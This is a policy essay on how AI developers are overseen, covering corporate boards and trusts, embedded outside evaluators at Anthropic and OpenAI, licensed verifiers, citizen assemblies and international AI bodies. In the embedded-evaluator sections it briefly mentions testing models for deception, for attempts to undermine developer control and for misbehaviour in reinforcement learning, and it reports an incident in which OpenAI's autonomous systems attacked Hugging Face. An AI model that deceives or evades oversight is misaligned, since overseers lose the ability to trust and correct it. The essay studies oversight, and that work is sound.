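Meta's Oversight Board has the strongest design of any company-created body, although it reviews decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, not the development of AI models. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations.

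Meta treated the two kinds of decision differently in a 2023 case from Cambodia. The board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had consistently followed its rulings on posts and had implemented about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. That share is high for a body that cannot force Meta to adopt them, but it counts major and minor recommendations equally. Many asked for modest changes, such as telling users which rule they had broken or translating the rules into more languages. A company can accept dozens of these and refuse the few that would change how it does business.

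Meta has made its largest decisions without consulting the board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and departed from its regular procedure, but Meta did not reverse the changes. Meanwhile the board's remit has grown in smaller ways, and in January 2026 it took its first case about a permanent account ban.

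So the board passes a narrow version of the obedience test, because Meta restores or removes posts against its own first judgement, year after year. But each post matters little to Meta, and the company still decides how much money to add to the trust. A comparable AI board might have the final word on whether a chatbot should have refused one question, but only advise on whether the company should release the chatbot.

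### Power over a company's directors

Anthropic took a different approach in 2023 with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors rather than review its decisions. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company, and the arrangement lets their share of the board grow in stages to a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

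The power of Anthropic's trust to appoint directors is stronger on paper than any adviser's power, because directors can replace the chief executive. Critics point to a clause that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and they complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not published how large. If investors can remove the trust when it matters, its authority lasts only as long as they tolerate it. However, a trust that nobody could alter might lock the company into a design that had stopped working. Anthropic's managers also welcomed both directors the trustees chose, so these appointments are weak evidence of what would happen if the trustees chose someone the managers opposed.

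OpenAI went through that kind of conflict in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it lacked the support of a group that would lose something if its decision failed. Such a group had protected the French reforms in the Rhineland. OpenAI's employees and investors did have something to lose, but they opposed the board.

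### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 the two companies tried another form of oversight, letting outside researchers work inside them. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo argues that pre-release tests could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

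Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Altman then made a similar promise. Anthropic's evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable without releasing information that rivals or criminals could use. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Its terms, quoted in a Ukrainian news report (Sizov 2026), allow it to remove information only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

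METR's first report from inside the company came out on 5 November, and its evidence was much thinner than those terms suggest. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions would keep other developers from speeding up.

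The timing may explain the difference, because the work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms. If so, the next report will show how effective the new terms are.

Publication gives an evaluator influence only if readers can check the findings and act on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's estimate set off calls for regulation. In Britain, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the deletions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company thus decided to withhold from an elected committee evidence that the evaluator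 had seen.

An earlier exercise had gone more smoothly. In February and March 2026, METR examined how AI agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies held back nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The later study dealt with the speed of a company's research, which its competitors would very much like to know. Companies seem to disclose less as the subject becomes more valuable, and the speed of AI research may be the subject on which the public most needs an outside check.

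### What happens after an unwelcome finding

METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and judged that the report itself did not establish it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It published its review of the original text along with an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

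Similarly, in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

These are real signs of independence, and a paid consultant might have been gentler. But as far as the record shows, the only result was a change to a document. Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what to do about it.

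OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's project to contract work.

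The terms let OpenAI limit an unwelcome finding in several ways without forbidding it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication and to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo says a finding cannot be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

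Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. This is a serious gap, because internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

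One clause in the agreement partly makes up for this by sending the complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that staff cannot settle. Anthropic's public terms for METR contain a stronger right to publish, but Transluce's agreement names a body with formal authority that will read everything. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is a reason not to expect too much from that committee.

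Critics told NPR that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. This reply is partly fair, since these are pilots that no law required OpenAI to run.

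### Who pays and who can end it

| Arrangement | Who pays | How it can end | What an unwelcome finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta stops adding to the trust | Meta must comply on a single post and may refuse on policy |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies access and computing | Anthropic withdraws access | METR publishes, with deletions it can criticise |
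| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | After six weeks, with a larger study intended for 2027 | Transluce publishes on released models only; a board committee gets everything |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is no check on the company. Gyges writes that METR has too few people and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

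The staffing numbers support Gyges. METR's autumn study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to assess how an entire company does research. The objection about ties is harder to judge. People who understand frontier models well enough to examine them have usually worked with others who build them, so a rule that excluded every friendship might exclude most of the competent evaluators. The May and November reviews also suggest that friendship has not kept METR quiet. Gyges' strongest point is that METR's authority is revocable, because METR cannot change that through good conduct.

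A company cannot threaten to cut an evaluator's fee if it pays none. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that the organisation accepts no compensation for this work, only access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. But an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing inside the companies still has reason to keep its access, and donors have to pay the salaries. Donations would probably not cover a team working inside every developer all year.

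Anthropic is also trying corporate funding. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. That would be about $200 million a year from each, or about 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers it examines. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

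### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would keep private evaluators but require companies to use them. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would decide what safety results it wanted and license private organisations to secure them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of the licensees. A milder California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have let developers volunteer for certification by a state-approved body in exchange for some protection in lawsuits. It did not become law. The draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan falls between the two, with compulsory audits and optional advice.

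A licence would give the verifier a legal footing that METR and Transluce lack, and private firms could pay salaries that government testing bodies cannot. Anthropic could no longer end an examination by withdrawing laptops. Several verifiers could also try different methods, which is useful because there is no agreement on the right tests.

The main objection is that developers that choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms, and regulators have since been wary of any action that might leave three. If only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, the threat to revoke a verifier's licence will be equally weak. Legal protection for certified developers would make a lenient verifier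 even more valuable.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat bears directly on this objection. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the results in 2013, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories:

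1. The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the factory.
3. A second team repeated some of the measurements to check the first.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The same kinds of firms did the same job as before. Changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work was enough to make them much more honest, and the regulator's power to punish gave factories a reason to respond.

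A licensing law for AI could copy the random assignment and the common pool fairly easily, though with three or four big developers and as few qualified verifiers, the same pairs would soon be matched again. The repeat measurements would be much harder to copy. A second inspector can take another reading from the same chimney, but two competent teams studying the same company's research could reach estimates as far apart as 1.3 and 3. As with the Indonesian road audits, repeat checks would work best on plain facts, such as whether a developer gave its verifier every model it was using internally.

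## Do citizen panels on AI outlast their sponsors?

Most citizen panels on AI disband before their sponsor has decided what to do with their advice, so they have little chance of outlasting that sponsor. The few participatory bodies that have lasted, in East Belgium and for a time in Brazilian cities, had the backing of a law or a governing party and real decisions to make.

Among proposals for overseeing AI, citizen panels are closest in aim to village development committees. Sponsors set up both to give ordinary residents a say in matters that a few powerful people usually decide. But GoBifo's village committees ran projects for more than three years, whereas most AI panels meet for a few days.

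### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a citizen panel that meets for several days and follows a fixed sequence. The German-speaking region of East Belgium, which has about 80,000 residents and its own parliament, held one on housing in 2021 and 2022. Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* describes how it went:

1. The organisers chose a question, in this case how politicians could create affordable and sustainable housing for all.
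2. They sent 1,000 invitations to people drawn by lot.
3. From those who were interested, they put together a group that resembled the population in age, gender, place of residence, education and occupation. These assemblies have 25 to 50 members.
4. The members heard evidence from experts, a social housing tenant and a student who had shared a home with young disabled people.
5. They deliberated, which means that they discussed the evidence and tried to agree on recommendations. After six sessions in less than four months, they had 45.
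6. A parliamentary committee replied in July 2022, and parliament discussed what the government had done in November 2023.

Balancing a panel corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. If 50 of 1,000 invited people accept and most of them are graduates, the organisers can still choose a group with the right share of graduates. But if all 50 enjoy talking about politics, the panel can't include people who don't.

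The sponsor's reply largely determines how much authority an assembly has, and many sponsors promise nothing beyond listening.

### Belgium's panel on AI

The Belgian foreign ministry held a panel on AI in early 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the EU. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) reports that 60 Belgians spent three weekends in Brussels discussing how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

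The ministry asked for broad "visions", not recommendations. The panel produced nine key messages, including that AI should assist workers, not replace them. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) records that the organisers presented the results to politicians, companies and a charitable foundation on 25 May. A ministry official had promised to pass the work on to the political level, but nobody was required to respond. The organisers called the panel a "message to society, not just political players".

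The timing also limited what the panel could change. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. The ministry hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a much vaguer document, which the EU adopted in June.

Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel in person, call it "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave the appearance of public consent to a policy officials had already settled under heavy lobbying from technology companies. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The suggested reading included a book by Microsoft's president. When participants seemed too critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the selection of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

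Changing the speakers is the most damaging of these details, because it suggests that the sponsor had a result in mind. It is less clear that the sponsor got the result it wanted. A Belgian presidency text carried by Press Club acknowledged that EU policy did not deal sufficiently with the panel's worries about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. Petit and Oleart also had no comparison panel with different experts, so they cannot show how much the speakers influenced the outcome, and the sixty Belgians might have wanted Europe to compete in AI anyway.

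### What AI companies did with public input

In 2023 three AI companies asked the public how their models should behave. Each of them decided alone what to do with the answers.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants, chosen to resemble the adult population, used Polis, an online tool for voting on one another's short statements without discussing them. They cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written.

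Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic never released that model as a product, but Claude 3, which it launched in March 2024, included one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities. The public therefore had a very small influence on a product that millions of people used. Anthropic had no obligation to adopt that principle or to consult the public again.

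OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on the work. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. It compared their views with its own rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules where the two differed, deciding itself which changes to make.

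In October 2023, Meta held a "community forum" on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A later forum, on AI agents, involved nearly 900 people in five other countries. Stanford polls the participants, has them discuss the subject in small groups with briefing materials, and polls them again. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it. Such a forum produces a set of percentages, which Meta can take into account without having to accept or refuse a recommendation.

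Companies may also control how the public's views become rules. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* points out that if a single language model drafts a constitution from public comments, the whole process traces back to the lab that built the model, with no independent record to check it against. The essay suggests having several models argue over the draft. That would at least leave a record of their disagreements, but it would not make a company follow the result.

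### Assemblies in 2025 and 2026

Recent assemblies on AI have mostly had sponsors with little power over it. In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, convened 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they made 20 proposals, published alongside a survey of 734 residents. The center says its aims are to produce knowledge and inform public debate. It cannot carry out the proposals, and no government had promised to answer them.

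In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* announced a report in which assembly participants called for a legal duty to show public benefit before private companies could use data from Scotland's health service.

The Brussels assembly has a more powerful sponsor, the regional government, which invited about 65 residents to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss how to make digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). It is the fourth in a series of climate assemblies, so the format has at least survived several rounds.

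Nobody has yet convened a global assembly on AI with a formal role in decisions. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such assemblies part of international AI governance. The British nonprofit Connected by Data runs it as "interim secretariat". An earlier report by the same group, as summarised by the Living Library, set out five designs, including assemblies that would review the conclusions of AI summits and scientific reports.

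### Why Brazilian cities dropped participatory budgeting

Participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, around 1990, lets residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. This gives them far more power than any AI panel has had. *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* cites a count of almost 12,000 programmes in 71 countries, but adds that the practice has nearly disappeared from Brazil.

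Bezerra and Junqueira (2022), in *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, find that 267 Brazilian municipalities used participatory budgeting for at least one mayoral term between 1989 and 2016. The number using it peaked at 137 in 2004, about one in 40 of the country's municipalities, and then fell steadily.

In Porto Alegre, the programme survived for more than a decade after its sponsor lost power, but its influence over the budget declined. The Workers' Party, which had created it, lost the 2004 city election after 16 years in power. Later mayors continued to praise the programme but gave it less money and political support. The city suspended it in 2017, and WRI's *What if Citizens Set City Budgets?* notes the irony that the rest of the world was still praising it.

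Researchers disagree about why participatory budgeting declined across Brazil. The political scientist Wendy Hunter argued that the Workers' Party had used it to show voters how the party governed, and lost interest after winning the presidency in 2002. Bezerra and Junqueira think this explains too little, because cities run by parties of every kind abandoned the programme. The share of Workers' Party cities using it had also begun to fall in 2000, before the party won nationally.

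The article puts more weight on budget limits. Residents can only allocate what the law leaves free, which is mostly investment in things such as roads and buildings. From the late 1990s, national rules required cities to spend fixed shares on health and education, and a law passed in 2000 limited deficits. Cities cut investment because it was the easiest thing to cut. One study cited in the article estimates that municipal investment fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave a street that residents had voted for, but projects that required buying land or getting outside funding often took longer than the mayor's term. Residents saw that projects they had chosen were not built, and mayors gained fewer votes from the programme.

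Bezerra and Junqueira used data on all Brazilian municipalities from 1996 to 2016 and found that cities were more likely to keep participatory budgeting if the same political group stayed in power, if they had a larger budget per resident and if they invested more. These are correlations, and richer cities may also have had better administrators or stronger neighbourhood groups. But the results fit the history of Porto Alegre, and both politics and money may matter, since a new mayor with a tight budget has two reasons to let the assemblies lapse.

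A panel on AI could lose its power in the same way. If a company or government lets residents decide on matters that later become expensive or constrained by other rules, it can keep holding the meetings while leaving residents less and less to decide.

### East Belgium's permanent council

East Belgium's parliament established a permanent system of citizens' assemblies by decree in February 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, all former assembly members, chooses topics, convenes a new assembly for each one and follows up on the results. The parliament employs a permanent secretary to support it. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Belgium* (2024), the assemblies' recommendations cannot be binding because Belgian law allows only elected representatives to make decisions.

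Parliament in the German-speaking Community must respond to citizens' recommendations and explain each rejection. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) describes three public meetings. Citizens present their recommendations at the first. Politicians say which ones they support at the second, four to six weeks later, and report on what they have done at the third, a year after that.

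Gebauer and colleagues classified the politicians' responses to the first two assemblies:

| Response | Care (14 recommendations) | Inclusive education (31) | Both (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Already exists" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Politicians therefore supported 26 of the 45 in some form. But major changes usually meant a different aim or a quite different approach, so only 15, a third of the total, stayed close to what the citizens had asked for. The care assembly, for example, wanted several interchangeable routes into nursing, as in Germany. The government feared that this would lower standards and instead made it easier for people with some training in care to continue their studies. The table also shows only support at the time, not what the government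 eventually did.

The education assembly did worse partly because the pandemic interrupted it and members dropped out. In both assemblies, members knew little about existing policy or about which matters the region controls, and politicians joined the process only at the end. The council has since begun giving new members a briefing booklet.

Supporters of the system give a more generous count. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. The first three assemblies alone made 90, so parliament adopted fewer than half. The results include scholarships for student nurses, relatives' councils in care homes and an advisory board for disabled people. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) also lists a ban on smartphones in schools from 2025, after one group of citizens proposed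 a partial ban and another a total one.

These changes are real but are weak evidence that politicians acted because of the citizens' recommendations. Gebauer and colleagues found that politicians often gave full support when a recommendation fitted reforms already under way, and could not tell how far politicians were simply picking the recommendations they liked. The rest of Belgium also restricted phones in schools in 2025, without such an assembly.

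The evidence on survival is stronger. The system survived the 2024 regional election and a change of government, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community was still discussing the seventh assembly's recommendations, on life in old age, in February 2026. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) credit the decree, which makes assemblies compulsory. They belong to the project's official observation team and have followed it since it began, so they know it well but are not wholly detached from it.

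Politicians have also gained some control over the agenda. Under an amendment that every party supported, the parliament's leadership can propose topics, and at least one topic must come from it. Velghe and colleagues think this could make the advice more useful, since parliament will ask about laws it is planning, but they want researchers to watch how much influence parliament gains. The council has gained informal power too. The original rules entitled it only to written updates, but its representatives now meet ministers regularly and attend committee sessions. The few Burundian health committees that worked well also did so by talking informally to local leaders.

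Unlike the village programmes, East Belgium's council kept its sponsor. The parliament that pays for the council also receives its advice, sees its members often and has to explain itself to them in public. The council is therefore a good model for a parliament that wants advice on AI, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would keep listening to a panel it had come to dislike.

### Does legitimacy give a panel authority?

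Some advocates expect a panel to have authority simply because the public will regard its members as fair representatives. Landemore and Tang (2026) rely on a version of this idea in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which compares the AI race to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would prefer the stag but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Companies and governments might likewise slow down together if each could be sure that its rivals were slowing down too. Outside evaluators can check on the companies, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies invited. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that everyone could believe.

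That works only if people outside the room know the assembly exists and care what it concludes. In East Belgium, few seem to. Krickel, a reporter for the regional broadcaster BRF, wrote in the system's fifth year that it was still little known, and that only about three dozen people had come to an event meant to publicise it. Topics suggested by the public also originally needed 100 signatures, or about one resident in 800. Only two of the 13 topics in the first round got that many. Velghe and colleagues say that later suggestions rarely did either, and parliament dropped the requirement. If a permanent council in a region of 80,000 people is so little known, a global assembly would find it much harder to win attention.

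Low awareness of a panel does not prove that people would distrust it if they heard of it. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people in Northern Ireland were more likely to see a panel as legitimate if they thought its members were like them. But saying in a survey that you would accept a panel's decision shows much weaker support than getting angry at a government that ignores one.

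France's citizens' convention on climate was a better test because it was famous. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without a filter". He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others, even though the publicity made breaking the promise embarrassing. The members later rated the government's response about three out of ten.

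The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, also objects to such panels in principle. She calls them a "shortcut" because they expect millions of people to defer to a few dozen who have studied the question. In her words, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Defenders can reply that people already defer to juries and parliaments, but voters can remove their representatives and courts enforce jury verdicts.

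### Is one decision enough?

A panel need not be permanent for its decision to last. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 members of the public and a judge, spent five months on abortion and in 2017 recommended ending the near-total ban in Ireland's constitution. The government held a referendum in May 2018, and 66% voted to remove the ban. The assembly closed a month later, which did not affect the new law. In Sierra Leone, many drying floors likewise outlasted the committees that had chosen them.

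Ireland's assembly succeeded partly because the question then went to voters, who had more authority. The referendum met Lafont's objection, since every voter had a say and nobody had to defer to the assembly's 99 citizens. Public opinion had also been moving towards reform for years, and politicians who considered the subject risky welcomed the help.

Some questions about AI could follow the same route, such as whether police may use live face recognition in public places. A parliament could promise in advance to vote on an assembly's answer and then put the result into law. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that this rarely requires them to diagnose a technical emergency.

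A single decision is less useful when the subject keeps changing. An assembly could decide in 2027 how much risk of catastrophe from an AI model is acceptable, but somebody would have to work out whether each new model stayed within that limit and stop the ones that did not. The assembly would have disbanded by then, so this work would fall to a regulator or evaluator, which would need durable authority of its own.

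## Could an international AI safety institute be built quickly and last?

Governments could probably found an international AI safety institute within a year or two. Persuading the leading AI developers and their home countries to accept its decisions would probably take much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. It took another 14 years to agree on standard terms for inspecting all the nuclear material in a country without nuclear weapons.

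### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to an international institute is a network of national ones. Nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The members founded the network on a joint mission statement rather than a treaty, and each pays its own staff.

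The network's main work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first exercise on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. Later exercises covered AI agents and a range of languages. The exercises gave the testers useful practice but required very little of developers.

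The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its title as the American and British institutes had from theirs. No agreement requires the US centre to keep taking part.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all governments. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence. Neither body can test a model or demand information from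 a company. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

China has moved fastest. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai less than a year later, on 16 July 2026. On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the treaty. (Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a country.) By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026).

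WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a permanent secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and none of these involves inspecting developers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that most members have limited technical capability and raises the question of whether the organisation will end up spreading Chinese standards. The members listed in August included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, the UK or any EU country.

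In November WAICO was still setting itself up. Governments began signing the agreement for the International Mangrove Center, another new treaty body based in China, in November 2024. Five of them, including China, had to ratify it, and the center's council first met on 26 July 2026, some 20 months after the signing (International Mangrove Center, *Welcome Member States*, 2026). At that pace WAICO's council would first meet in about March 2028, although China's quick ratification may bring the date forward.

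The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding treaty that commits governments to protect human rights when they use or regulate AI, but it creates no testing body. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU among the parties that signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. The EU did not ratify it until May 2026, and Canada, Japan and Israel have signed but not ratified.

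| Body | Legal footing | Money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Joint mission statement | Members pay their own staff | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | UN staff support it | None; it writes reports |
| UN dialogue | General Assembly resolution | UN staff support it | None; it is a meeting |
| WAICO | Treaty, with ratification under way | No published figure | None among its stated functions |

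### What governments and researchers propose

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The suggested starting point is a set of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Governments can write and sign an AI treaty in a year, as they did with WAICO's. But that treaty mostly offers its members help, whereas under a testing regime the United States and China would be asked to open their leading companies to foreigners.

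In the United States, by contrast, President Trump had company executives sign an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed promise that both governments and companies have signed so far. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

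The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They are more guarded about outside testing. They will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already decides which evaluators to admit could sign without changing anything. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common format, and to explore whether a mechanism for sharing warnings would help. They set no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

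Researchers and companies have put forward more ambitious designs, most of them based on an existing organisation.

**An inspectorate like the IAEA.** In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and limit deployment. Their reason was that they thought AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that companies start voluntarily, individual countries follow, and the agency come last.

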